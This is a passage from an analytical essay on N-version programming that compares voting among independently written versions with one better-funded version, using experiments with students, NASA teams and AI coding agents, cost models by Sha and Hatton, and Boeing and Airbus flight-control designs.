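In the study described earlier, Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They had 23 models each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total. In 12 attempts the agent did not deliver the required program, 5 programs crashed, and 4 gave wrong answers in the acceptance test. The remaining 48 were then run on the million inputs. As Shape of Code notes, the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program, so these 48 are the better ones.

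Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. There were 429 joint failures, nearly four times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. Most came from the circle mistake described earlier. Many programs decided whether three points fit inside a circle of limited radius by measuring the circle through all three. That works if no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees. If one does, a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side also contains all three points.

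The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit in a circle of radius 2 around (2, 0), but the circle through all three has radius 2.5. If the limit is 2.2, a correct program reports that the points fit, and the faulty programs report that they do not. The mistake only matters when the triangle is flat and the limit lies between the two radii, so it is hard to find by random testing. If it affects 419 inputs in a million, as the published figures suggest, 200 random inputs have about an 8% chance of revealing it.

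A few other failures came from the specification, which leaves open whether a program should compare an angle directly or first subtract it from a full circle. The two methods give the same result in exact arithmetic but not always under the specification's rounding rule, so some programs by one Gemini model differed from the answer key in very close cases.

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible triples of programs. The average program failed on 387 inputs per million, and the average triple on 131. Of the triples, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

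Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures. Almost any vote overrules such a program, and a modest amount of extra testing would probably have exposed it. The published counts for the other programs are exactly consistent with 18 of them failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 triples contain at least two of the 18, which accounts for nearly all of the 5,452 triples that ever failed. Without the worst program, the average single version fails on 173 inputs and the average triple on about 136, so the vote removes only about a fifth of the failures.

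This is the hard-case effect from the warehouse table. On the 419 inputs, 18 of 48 authors are wrong, a difficulty of 0.375, close to the 0.4 assumed for the recharging clause. Three authors outvote such an error only slightly more often than one author avoids it. Comparing the programs would reveal much more, because all three contain the mistake in only 816 triples, fewer than 5%. In every other triple with an affected program, the programs disagree on these inputs, and somebody who investigated could find out why.

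### Twelve models on 224 problems

The launch problem is a single task with an unusual structure. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the dependence between failures of programs written for 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve language models wrote the programs in five programming languages, using three wordings of the prompt. The researchers left out problems that nearly all or hardly any programs solved, and discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests.

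The researchers tested independence separately for each pair of programs. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, they would share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average by chance. The researchers measured how many standard deviations the actual overlap was above this average. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, the overlap expected by chance is 0.9, and failing the same three puts them 3.0 standard deviations above that. On ordinary inputs, the overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above chance across all pairs, and 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average rose to 3.39 and the proportion to 72%.

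The baseline treats all tests as equally difficult, so some of this dependence arises because certain tests are hard for every program. The researchers reduced this effect by keeping edge cases separate. The cause makes no difference to a buyer, because voting loses just as much reliability whether two versions fail together from a common misconception or because the case is hard.

Extra versions raised reliability only slightly, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Reliability here means the proportion of problems on which a program, or a majority of programs, passes every test. Nogueira and colleagues also report that only 68% of the retained programs passed all their tests, which is hard to reconcile with 0.88, so the differences between the reliability figures are more trustworthy than the figures themselves. They also estimated how much reliability a vote would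 have gained if the programs had failed independently. Three versions achieved 43% of that gain and five achieved 44%, but three from the same model achieved only 27%. Mixing languages helped a little, and rewording the prompt hardly helped at all.

Choosing a better model to write the programs improved reliability more than adding models did. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached a reliability of 0.97 in mixed groups, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Some pairs of weak models gained nothing, and one became less reliable with five versions. Most of the twelve models were small or dated, so the exact figures may not hold for stronger ones. Stronger models tended to fail on different inputs from the others, but several programs written by the same strong model still failed together.

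The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. The task was to decide whether values on a grid are connected, and the programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid without checking where the values lay. A team that compares specifications on a handful of examples may likewise mistake three symptoms of one misunderstanding for three separate errors.

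### Three versions against one at a third of the cost

Almost all these gains come from comparing three versions with one of the three, so the effort was not equal. A single launch program given three times the hours would have beaten the three-version vote only if the extra work had cut its failures more than seventeenfold. The threshold is about thirteenfold for Iowa/Rockwell, fourfold for NASA, and threefold for the coding agents. Ordinary extra testing might achieve the last two, but a seventeenfold reduction from three times the work is much harder to achieve. These thresholds also leave out the work of coordinating many teams. NASA's 20 teams sent the coordinators about 3,000 questions, or 150 each.

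With coding agents, the easiest alternative to a vote may be to keep one good program. In Ron and colleagues' study, none of the eleven programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance test failed afterwards, so any one of them would have matched the best triple. But the researchers knew this only after a million tests against an answer key. Anyone choosing in advance would need evidence from similar tasks, which also takes effort to collect.

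By 1990, Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that compared N-version programming with other ways of spending the money. In that experiment, reported in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, Shimeall and Leveson (1991) applied five techniques to eight separately written programs. The techniques were voting among the versions, checks that the programmers had built into the code, testing, having people read the code step by step to work out what it did, and automatic analysis of how data flows through the code. Voting and built-in checks can tolerate a fault while the program runs, whereas the other three find faults so that somebody can remove them.

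*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a University of California, Irvine thesis that appears to describe the same work, concludes that a vote among untested programs may not improve reliability enough for systems where reliability matters. Voting should therefore not replace testing. Most of the faults were each found by only one of the five techniques, so a team that spends its whole budget on a single technique will miss many faults that another would have caught.

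This is the closest these experiments come to a fair test, but it compares the faults each technique found, not what each achieved per hour of work. It also gives little support for spending the whole budget on testing, since Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused the correlated failures. Knight and Leveson consider this plausible because people who write test data are likely to make the same mistakes as programmers.

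Comparing versions' outputs worked better for finding faults than voting did for tolerating them. Bishop reports that in a 1988 study by the same two researchers, running versions against each other found 123 of 270 faults, as many as any other method. On the launch programs it found 18 of 27, the same number as more laborious methods. When the Project on Diverse Software, the reactor-protection experiment described earlier, repeated its tests this way, it found 31 of 33. Bishop attributes part of the difference to procedure. The first two studies counted a fault as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program, so they missed faults when two wrong programs outvoted a correct one. In the reactor project, the researchers examined all three programs after any disagreement and reran the tests after each repair.

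## What splitting the effort does to each version

Three authors who share 120 hours get at most 40 hours each. Whether their three versions together do better than one 120-hour version depends on how much worse a version becomes when its author has a third of the time. Sha (2001) offered a way to work this out in *Using simplicity to control complexity*. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* summarises his answer as "almost always" one version, even if the faults in separate versions are uncorrelated.

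### Sha's argument for one version

The University of Illinois slides on Sha's model start from three postulates. The first is that more complex software is harder to make reliable. The second is that some bugs are much harder to remove than others, so programmers fix the obvious ones quickly and may never find the last few. The third is that the budget is finite, so n versions have to share it.

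The slides then propose a formula that satisfies the first two postulates. If C is the complexity of the program, E the effort spent on it and k a constant, the probability that it runs for a time t without failing is

R = exp(−kCt/E).

The failure rate is kC/E, so it doubles when the complexity doubles and halves when the effort doubles. Going from 10 hours of work to 20 halves the rate, and so does going from 100 to 200, but the second halving takes 100 extra hours instead of 10.

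Let λ = kCt/E, the number of failures to expect in time t from a single version that receives the whole budget. That version survives with probability exp(−λ). If three versions each receive E/3, each survives with probability r = exp(−3λ). A 2-out-of-3 vote works if at least two of them survive, which has probability 3r² − 2r³ if they fail independently and the voting program never fails. Substituting for r gives

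3exp(−6λ) − 2exp(−9λ).

### Where three versions overtake one

Sha concludes in the slides that redundancy is not better when the total effort is fixed. The slides do not give the point at which this changes, so the calculation here extends the model and is not Sha's result.

When λ is small, the single version fails with probability about λ. Each of the three versions fails with probability about 3λ, and the vote fails with probability about 3(3λ)² = 27λ². Three versions should therefore fail less often than one when λ is below roughly 1/27, or 0.037. The exact crossover is at 0.045, where both options fail 4.4% of the time. The second column of the table applies the formula to the slides' example component, which would run for ten years on average before failing if it received the whole budget.

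| λ | Running time | One version fails | Each of three versions fails | 2-out-of-3 vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4 days | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 5 weeks | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.26% |
| 0.045 | 5.4 months | 4.4% | 12.6% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 1 year | 9.5% | 25.9% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 15 years | 77.7% | 98.9% | 99.96% |

The slides compare equal budgets after one year, when λ is 0.1 and one version clearly does better than three with a vote. Over five weeks, three versions of the same component with a vote would do four times better than one. Sha's claim that splitting the effort makes each version worse holds for every λ, but the claim that one version does better than a vote holds only for fairly unreliable programs or long periods.

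The long periods also cause a problem because the formula treats a version that has failed once as permanently lost; R is the probability that a version has not failed at all by time t. This suits a burnt-out circuit board, but a program that gives a wrong answer in March may work again a second later, and if another version fails in September, the vote can mask both failures. Suppose each of the three lower-effort versions in the one-year example works again the day after it fails. The vote then fails only if two of them fail on the same day, which happens in about 0.07% of years if their failures are independent. That would make the vote more than a hundred times better than the single version, instead of nearly twice as bad.

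Real programs fall between these extremes because a failure can leave wrong values in a program's memory. This is why the Iowa/Rockwell vote gained more when the voting system could also repair a failed version's internal data.

A specification is more like the program that recovers, because one that is wrong about the robot's battery may still be right about people in aisles. One should therefore count λ per case rather than over a year of operation. The crossover is then at an error probability of 4.4% per case, below which three authors do better than one if their errors are independent. The single warehouse author misjudged 2.8% of runs, whereas three authors with a third of the time each would get 1.9% wrong by majority vote. The shared errors described earlier would eliminate so small an advantage.

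### Whether failures fall in proportion to effort

Under Sha's formula, a third of the effort leads to three times the failures, and the crossover depends heavily on that premise. Debugging has diminishing returns, but failures need not fall as 1/E.

Littlewood and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to the order in which testing finds faults. A fault that causes frequent failures tends to show up early, and removing it helps a lot. Later faults take longer to appear, and removing them helps less. Littlewood and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Adams of problem reports for large IBM systems, in which a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

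A simple model shows when this produces Sha's formula. Suppose testers run a program under realistic conditions and remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes φ failures per hour is still there after T hours with probability exp(−φT), so the failure rate that remains is, on average,

Σ φ exp(−φT), summed over all the faults.

If all faults appeared equally often, the failure rate would fall exponentially with debugging time T, much faster than 1/T. If there are as many faults that appear once in ten hours as once in a hundred hours, once in a thousand, and so on, it falls roughly as 1/T, which is Sha's assumption. If the rarer faults are also more numerous, it falls more slowly than 1/T. Adams's data suggest this last case, at least late in debugging.

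One can allow for this with an effort exponent a, making the failure rate proportional to 1/Eᵃ. Sha's formula has a = 1. If a is ½, a version with a third of the effort fails only 1.7 times as often rather than three times, and the crossover rises from 0.045 to 0.16. Three versions together then fail less often than a single version unless the single version would fail more than 15% of the time. If a is 2, each version with a third of the effort fails nine times as often, and the crossover drops to 0.0044. Hatton's opposite conclusion, that several ordinary versions are better than one excellent one, is easiest to defend if extra effort improves quality only slightly.

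Extra effort may eventually stop making a version more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They show a system whose failure rate had fallen to about one per hundred hours of use, and say that nobody could tell from the curve whether the rate would keep falling towards zero or level off as new faults replaced old ones. A team whose version has levelled off in this way loses very little by dividing its effort.

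Splitting the effort reduces debugging time disproportionately, because each programmer must first read the specification and write a program. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment spent about 21 hours on those steps before 27 hours of debugging. Three students with 16 hours each, a third of one student's total, would not have finished writing their programs. If one student had received the 143 hours that three versions took, about 122 would have been left for debugging, which is 4.6 times the debugging time for each version, with only three times the total hours.

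Even so, Sha's formula doesn't support a single version for the launch programs. It predicts that tripling the total effort would cut failures threefold, or 4.6-fold if only debugging counts. Both figures are far short of the seventeenfold cut needed to match the vote, and both are below the thirteenfold threshold for Iowa/Rockwell. NASA's fourfold threshold lies between them, so whether a single version would match the vote there depends on how much of the budget goes on fixed costs.

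Littlewood and colleagues make a similar comparison for a 1985 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, in which professional programmers built a system to commercial standards. The system used a recovery block, in which one version runs and a second takes over if a test rejects the first one's result. The second version masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have caused alone. If two versions take twice the effort of one, putting all that effort into a single version would do better only if the extra work removed more than 70% of its failures. Sha's formula predicts 50%. The second version didn't need all the functions of the first, so the two together may have taken less than double the effort.

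One kind of effort does follow 1/E almost exactly. To be 99% confident that a program fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, testers need about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For one in ten thousand they need about 46,000, and the protection software for the Sizewell B reactor in Britain passed a test of that length. But testers can run these tests on three versions and their vote as a single system, which takes three times the computing but not three times as many tests, so this part of the budget does not have to be divided among the versions.

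### What three versions cost

Sha divides the budget by three, which assumes that three versions cost three times as much as one. In practice, only some of the work, such as coding, has to be repeated in full. The requirements are written only once, and Bishop notes that comparing the programs' outputs can save effort in designing tests, since a disagreement reveals a fault before anybody has worked out the right answer. But multiple versions also add work, because somebody has to write a specification clear enough that the teams don't interpret it differently, build the voting program, coordinate the teams and deal with delays when one is late.

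Invented figures show how this adds up for a program that would take one team 100 hours.

| Work | One program | Three programs from one specification |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 25 | 30 |
| Design and coding | 40 | 120 |
| Testing | 35 | 60 |
| Coordination and voting program | 0 | 15 |
| Total hours | 100 | 225 |

Here three programs take 2.25 times as much effort as one. A team with a fixed budget can therefore give each program 44% of the effort that a single program would get, instead of 33%. In Sha's model this nearly doubles the crossover, from 0.045 to 0.087.

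Most of this saving comes from the shared requirements. If each team had to find out separately what the customer wants, the first row would rise from 30 hours to 75, the total would rise to 270, and the crossover would fall to 0.057. Separate specifications share even less work, because the whole job is finding out what the customer wants and writing it down. In the 120-hour voting option for the warehouse robot, each author gets 36 hours and the vote takes 12, so each version receives 30% of the budget. The crossover is then 0.036, lower than in Sha's original calculation.

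Scott and McAllister (1996), in *Cost modeling of N-version fault-tolerant software systems for large N*, looked for the cheapest system that would reach a fixed target reliability. They assumed that the versions, the voting program and the acceptance test, which checks a result before the system uses it, are all equally reliable. When these parts also had the same cost parameters, a three-version system was always the cheapest, and adding more versions raised the cost.

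Scott and McAllister also compared three techniques. N-version programming cost the most, recovery blocks cost much less, and a combination called the consensus recovery block cost the least, with costs differing by a factor of a hundred in some cases. The ranking depends on having an acceptance test as reliable as the programs it checks, which is easier for a sorted list than for a written objective. Because they compared fault-tolerant designs only with each other, their result supports stopping at three versions but doesn't show whether three are better than one.

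### Boeing and Airbus

Keeping programmers apart can make each version worse even if the hours stay the same. Boeing rejected diverse software on the 777 because it wanted its software engineers to keep talking to the system engineers, who define what the software has to do. It did put different processors in the redundant computers, which protects against hardware faults without separating the programmers.

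The original plan seems to have been to write the software in three languages, C, Ada and PL/M, according to a newsgroup post by Pilgrim, an engineer at BAE Systems, which supplied flight control equipment for the 777. The company later used only a subset of Ada, running on three kinds of processor. In another newsgroup post, *Re: Ada / Boeing 777*, Ward (1996) recalled an article in the magazine Byte about the other two teams. According to the article, their projects stopped after 18 months and their members became testers on the Ada version, because experts needed to work together. Ward did not believe this explanation. His post is weak evidence because it is a second-hand account from memory, but it describes almost exactly the choice between writing more versions and checking one version more.

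Boeing had also organised the rest of the 777 programme around communication. Glende, the programme's chief engineer for systems, complained in *The Boeing 777* (1997) that on earlier aircraft, departments had worked one after another and passed on incomplete information. Boeing therefore put engineers, manufacturing staff, suppliers and airline representatives into joint teams, 238 of them at the peak. Design changes and problems with fitting parts together fell by 60% to 90% compared with the earlier 767. Glende doesn't discuss software diversity, and most of his examples concern physical parts. Boeing introduced three-dimensional computer models at the same time, so one cannot tell from his figures how much of the improvement came from communication.

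Airbus chose diverse software for its A320, A330 and A340. Birkbeck's *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture* lists five computers, any of which can run the control software. Different teams wrote the software for each channel in different languages. According to Bishop, the computers work in pairs, with one monitoring the other. If their results differ by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down and another pair takes over. Airbus thus avoids relying on a majority vote among programs to choose the right answer, and a pair endangers the aircraft only if both of its programs go wrong in a similar way.

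The two companies' safety records could not show which choice was better. When Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse software, but they had too little public data to tell how much the diversity had helped. The authorities that certified the Airbus aircraft did not rely on the diversity. Aviation guidelines at the time let a manufacturer propose diversity in place of some other safeguards if it demonstrated the benefit.

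Boeing's objection also applies to specifications, but it depends on which conversations the team forbids. Three authors who aren't allowed to talk to one another can still each ask the warehouse manager about the battery, though the manager then has to answer many of the same questions three times. Sending every answer to all three would save the manager time, but one wrong answer could then mislead them all, as described earlier.

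### A simple fallback beside a complex system

Instead of several full versions, Sha proposes adding a much simpler program that performs only the functions safety requires. The complex program normally runs the system. A checking program monitors it and switches to the simple program if the complex one does something unsafe. The slides compare this to power steering, which makes a car easier to steer but keeps a mechanical connection in case the power fails.

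An earlier set of University of Illinois slides illustrates the design with a programming exercise. Joe knows how to write bubble sort, a slow but simple way of sorting a list, and has a 50% chance of getting the faster quicksort right. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. Joe can write both, run quicksort first, and switch to bubble sort if the result is out of order. If the check catches every mistake, he gets at least a B.

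*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* points out a gap in this check. If quicksort turns the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, the result is in order but a number is missing. Running both programs on the original list and comparing the results would catch this, but then every answer would have to wait for the slow program. The post leaves open whether such different programs fail independently.

In the slides' example, the fallback is a tenth as complex as the main program, and each program receives a full budget. According to the formula, the probability of failure within 15 years is 78% for the main program alone and 87% for a vote among three full-effort versions. The probability that both the main program and its fallback fail in that time is 11%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the switch to the fallback always works.

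The comparison is fairer if the two programs share one budget. If each gets half the effort, the probability that both fail within one year is 0.36%, compared with 9.5% for the main program alone with the whole budget. Within 15 years, the probabilities are 25% and 78%. In Sha's model, for every value of λ, splitting the budget is safer than spending it all on the main program, provided that the fallback is no more than half as complex. The result for the vote, by contrast, depends on the range.

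Much of the advantage comes from simplicity rather than redundancy. A fallback that received the whole budget and ran alone would have a 14% probability of failure after 15 years, lower than the pair's. But it would lack the functions that justified the complex program. The pair also counts as successful when only the fallback works, which means accepting reduced service, such as heavy steering or a slow sort.

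The Airbus design includes the same idea alongside its diverse software. Its secondary computers run simpler software with only the critical functions, according to the Birkbeck description. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists the modes in which these aircraft can fly as Normal, Alternate and Direct Law, with a mechanical backup.

The warehouse robot could have a fallback too. Its planner would follow the full ten-clause objective, while a separate, simpler program would enforce one carefully reviewed rule that the robot must abandon its current plan and go to the charger when it has only just enough charge left to get there. This would save the robot on its second trip, even though nobody had noticed Author A's mistake, because somebody recognised a flat battery as a danger and wrote the rule without repeating A's misreading. If neither the objective nor the fallback covers a loss of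 network contact, the fallback offers no protection when it happens.

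## Whether redundancy pays more or less as quality rises

In Sha's model, one version is the better choice because dividing the budget makes each version worse. Les Hatton argued instead, in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* (1997), that separate versions running in parallel are significantly more reliable than even a state-of-the-art single version, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

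### Hatton's argument

The argument compares two ratios. The first, h, is the failure probability of a program developed with an ordinary process divided by that of one developed with the best available process. The second, G, is the gain from voting, or the failure probability of one ordinary version divided by that of a 2-out-of-3 vote among such versions. If three ordinary versions cost as much as one version developed with the best process, the vote is more reliable whenever G is larger than h.

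Hatton took G from the Knight–Leveson launch experiment and judged that h was smaller. The unrounded launch data give a gain of 19, slightly more than the 17 from the rounded figures. Suppose, for illustration, that the best process makes programs fail a tenth as often as ordinary ones. Three ordinary launch programs with a vote would then fail about half as often as one excellent program. With NASA's fourfold gain, they would instead fail two and a half times as often as the excellent program.

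h is plausibly limited. *Reexamining the Fault Density–Component Size Connection* (Hatton, 1997) suggests that programmers may be unable to get below a certain number of faults per thousand lines. Once a single version reached such a limit, spending more on it would improve it little. The launch, NASA and Iowa/Rockwell programs differed about sixfold in fault density, but fault density is a poor substitute for failure probability. The launch programs had more faults per line than NASA's, yet by Knight and Leveson's figures they failed less often.

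Hatton also claimed that the advantage of several versions grows with the reliability a buyer wants. This would be true if versions failed independently. If each version failed with probability p, a majority vote among three would fail with probability of about 3p², so voting would reduce the failure probability by a factor of about 1/(3p). Improving the versions from one failure in a thousand to one in ten thousand would raise that factor from about 330 to about 3,300.

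Shared errors limit this gain. With a shared fraction β, the gain is 1/(β + 3(1 − β)²p), which can never exceed 1/β. A gain of 19 at the launch programs' failure rate corresponds to a β of about 0.05 and a maximum gain of about 20, so better programs would have gained hardly anything more from a vote unless β had also fallen. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, object that Hatton treated convenient ratios as physical constants without describing any process that would keep them fixed.

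### Dropping the worst launch programs

In their 2000 reply, Littlewood and colleagues used the launch data to test the claim that the advantage grows. To imitate a better process, they removed programs one at a time, starting with the one that failed most often. After each removal, they recalculated the average failure probability of the remaining programs and of all possible triples of them. The table gives some of their results.

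| Worst programs dropped | Failures per million inputs, one version | Failures per million inputs, 2-out-of-3 vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 698 | 36.7 | 19 |
| 1 | 354 | 31.7 | 11 |
| 4 | 191 | 25.8 | 7 |
| 5 | 157 | 11.6 | 14 |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 12 | 31 | 1.3 | 25 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.22 | 54 |

The gain first falls from 19 to 7 and then rises, with large fluctuations, to 92. It falls at first because the worst program produced about half of all the failures, but most triples that included it outvoted it. Dropping it therefore halves the failure rate of the average single version but improves the average triple by only 14%. The coding agents' worst program had the same effect.

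The fifth program has the opposite effect because it often failed together with others. Removing it lowers the average failure rate by 18% for single versions but by more than half for triples.

The gain of 92 is based on very few events. The twelve programs remaining at that point failed about 200 times in total across a million inputs, and the published rates imply that two of them failed together in only four cases. Removing the next program, which was not involved in any of those four joint failures, lowers the gain to 54. Removing one more eliminates all four, so the measured gain becomes infinite.

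Littlewood and colleagues also removed the most reliable programs first, to imitate a worse process. Without the six programs that never failed, the gain is 15. It falls to 8 when nine programs are left, then rises to nearly 16 when five are left. Overall, the launch data support Hatton's trend, though unevenly.

However, dropping whole programs is a poor imitation of a better process, which would remove individual errors. If a new test reveals a mistake that four teams have made, all four correct it and keep the rest of their work, including any other errors. Dropping the worst program removes all its errors but leaves any of those errors that other programs share. It also takes a million tests against an answer key to know which program to drop. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither data set came from an experiment designed to show how quality affects dependence.

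### Six conditions in the NASA experiment

The second test used the 20 NASA navigation programs, each of which had run on about 900,000 inputs. The experimenters had simulated sensor failures, which produced six operating conditions that varied widely in difficulty. The last column of the table adds a rough calculation that is not in the reply. It assumes that 17 failures per million are common to all versions and that all other failures are independent.

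| Failures per million inputs, one version | Failures per million inputs, 2-out-of-3 vote | Gain | Gain in the rough calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 | 11 |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 | 46 |
| 472 | 140 | 3.4 | 27 |
| 83 | 17 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 38 | 18 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Here voting mostly helps less where single versions are more reliable. It cuts the failure rate by a factor of 64 in the condition with the second-worst single-version failure rate, but only by a factor of about 2 in the condition with the best. In the three easiest conditions, the vote fails on 17 or 18 inputs per million, whether a single version fails on 38 or on 83. These remaining failures seem to come from a small group of shared errors, which voting cannot correct.

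The rough calculation uses a figure of 17 derived from those three conditions, so its agreement with them doesn't show that it is accurate. But it is also fairly close in the two hardest conditions. It is far off in the third row, where a sensor condition apparently made several programs fail together.

If the amount of shared error stays fixed while separate errors disappear, the gain rises at first and then falls. While separate errors dominate, a vote removes most of them, and a larger share as they become rarer. Once they are rare enough, shared errors make up most of what is left after the vote, and the gain falls towards 1. With 17 shared failures per million, the gain peaks at about 70, when a single version fails on about 0.24% of inputs. Hatton's trend would hold until versions became that reliable, and then reverse.

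The NASA data are also weak evidence, because the same 20 programs ran in all six conditions, so the difficulty of the inputs varied but the quality of the programming did not. The averages also depend on how often each condition occurs. If all six were equally common, the overall gain would be 13-fold, but in a system whose sensors rarely fail it would be closer to the fourfold figure quoted earlier.

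Littlewood and colleagues mention a 1995 simulation by Djambazov and Popov in which dependence between versions increased as the versions became more reliable, in line with the NASA data. In their own preliminary modelling, dependence could either rise or fall. They concluded that it is hard to predict which trend a project will follow, so Hatton's general recommendation is not trustworthy.

### What review does to shared errors

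Popov and Strigini look for the cause in the errors themselves. Their model lists every error that authors might make. Error i has probability pᵢ of remaining in a finished version after all inspection and testing, and it spoils a fraction qᵢ of the cases. On average,

- one version is wrong with probability Σ pᵢqᵢ
- two separately written versions are both wrong with probability Σ pᵢ²qᵢ.

This is the difficulty function again, applied to whole errors instead of single cases. The model also assumes that the errors in a version occur independently and never affect the same case. Popov and Strigini call these assumptions "obviously false", but argue that they do little harm and are easier to check than Hatton's.

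If a better process halves every pᵢ, one version is wrong half as often and two versions are wrong together a quarter as often, so the factor by which a second version reduces failures doubles. Popov and Strigini prove a similar result for the probability that two versions share any error. Reducing all errors in the same proportion is the best case for Hatton's argument, but Popov and Strigini consider it hardly realistic.

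If the process reduces only one error, the result depends on how common that error already is. The two sums above imply that making it rarer lowers the gain if its pᵢ is less than half the probability that a second version is wrong when the first is. In the warehouse example that probability is 34%, so the threshold is 17%. Authors get the network clause wrong 10% of the time, so perfecting it lowers the gain from a second author. Reducing errors in the recharging clause, which 40% get wrong, raises the gain.

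Popov and Strigini state this rule the other way round in their summary, apparently because of a sign error, but their formulas support the version given here. Suppose two errors are possible, with probabilities of 10% and 1%. One version contains an error 10.9% of the time, and two versions share one 1.01% of the time, a ratio of 10.8. If a new check eliminates the rarer error, those two rates fall to 10% and 1%, and the ratio falls to 10.

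The next table shows the effect of four kinds of review on the three warehouse texts. All the figures are invented. Each review removes a quarter of an average author's errors, so the reviews differ only in which kind of error they remove.

| Review | One author wrong | 2-out-of-3 vote wrong | Gain from the vote | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.80% | 2.13% | 1.3 | 0.35% |
| A separate reviewer for each text, who finds a quarter of the errors on every clause | 2.10% | 1.29% | 1.6 | 0.15% |
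| One reviewer for all the texts, who finds a given error in every text or in none | 2.10% | 1.60% | 1.3 | 0.26% |
| Reviewers who find seven in eight errors on aisles and network contact, but none on recharging | 2.10% | 1.77% | 1.2 | 0.32% |
| Reviewers who find 35% of the errors on recharging and no others | 2.10% | 1.21% | 1.7 | 0.11% |

The second and third rows show that "removing both kinds of error alike" can mean two things. If three authors make the same mistake and each text has its own reviewer, the mistake survives in all three texts only if every reviewer misses it. The number of shared errors then falls faster than the number of other errors. If a single reviewer checks all three texts and misunderstands the recharging clause, the mistake stays in all of them and the gain does not change. Separate reviewers may do no better if they find the same clause hard, because reviewers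 have a difficulty function too.

In the fourth row, review removes individual slips but leaves the shared misreading, as in the easiest NASA conditions. The versions are better, but extra authors add less. For a team that reconciles its texts perfectly, so that only errors common to all three remain, the gain falls from 8.1 to 6.6. With separate reviewers who treat all clauses alike, the gain rises to 14.

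Experiments give weak evidence for both patterns. Shared faults seem to have outlasted separate ones in the UCLA flight-control programs, but acceptance testing in Hong Kong removed most of the shared ones too. The Hong Kong testers had correct answers to compare with, so they could find a mistake no matter how many teams had made it. Reviewers of a specification don't have such answers and must rely on their own understanding of what the manager wants.

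### Insurance against a bad version

Another reason to pay for several versions, even if the average gain is small, is that they insure a buyer against ending up with one unusually unreliable program. Littlewood and colleagues make this point, noting that software projects produce very variable results. The insurance can be worth buying even if the versions turn out to have no faults, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns.

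In the launch experiment, a buyer who commissioned one program from a randomly chosen student would have had a 1 in 27 chance of getting the worst, which failed nearly fourteen times as often as the average. Popov and Strigini note that combining versions in that experiment greatly reduced the spread of failure probabilities, as well as the average.

They also set a minimum for the protection if no error has more than a 10% chance of remaining in a version and one correct version out of two is enough. When many small errors are possible, so that their sum roughly follows a normal distribution, the upper limit a buyer can place on a pair's failure probability is a third or less of the limit for a single version, at the same level of confidence. If no error has more than a 1% chance of remaining, the pair's limit is about a tenth of the single version's. These figures are untested on the launch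 programs, which had too few faults for the normal approximation to fit.

How much redundancy helps depends on what makes a version bad. Suppose one warehouse author in twenty is careless enough to spoil the whole text. A single-author team has a 5% risk of this. In a vote among three, carelessness can decide the outcome only if at least two authors are careless, a 0.7% chance. The same vote helps little against the common misreading of the recharging clause, lowering the risk only from 40% to 35%. Reconciliation lowers it to 6.4%, provided somebody settles every disagreement correctly.

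Writing several specifications on a fixed budget gives each author less time, so the typical specification gets worse. A buyer may still accept a higher average error in return for a smaller chance of a disaster. Littlewood and colleagues described this possibility but knew of no study that had found a case of it.

### What a team would have to measure

Hatton's premise that a better process brings limited benefit remains a plausible assumption. His premise that voting brings a large gain holds for the launch programs but not for NASA's. His claim that redundancy's advantage keeps growing with quality is not true in general, because it requires shared errors to fall faster than other errors.

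To settle a particular case, a team needs h and G for its own kind of work. To estimate h, it would have to compare texts written with the whole budget to texts written with a third of it. It should measure G on the texts written with a third of the budget, because those are the ones it would combine. A gain measured on more polished texts could be too high or too low. Littlewood and colleagues regarded measuring the dependence as an open problem, and predicting how it would change with reliability as a harder one.

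Littlewood and colleagues consider splitting the budget most doubtful when a project can freely move effort between versions. They consider it least doubtful when more work on any version would no longer help, or when the project combines existing products. A team writing a new specification is normally in the first situation.

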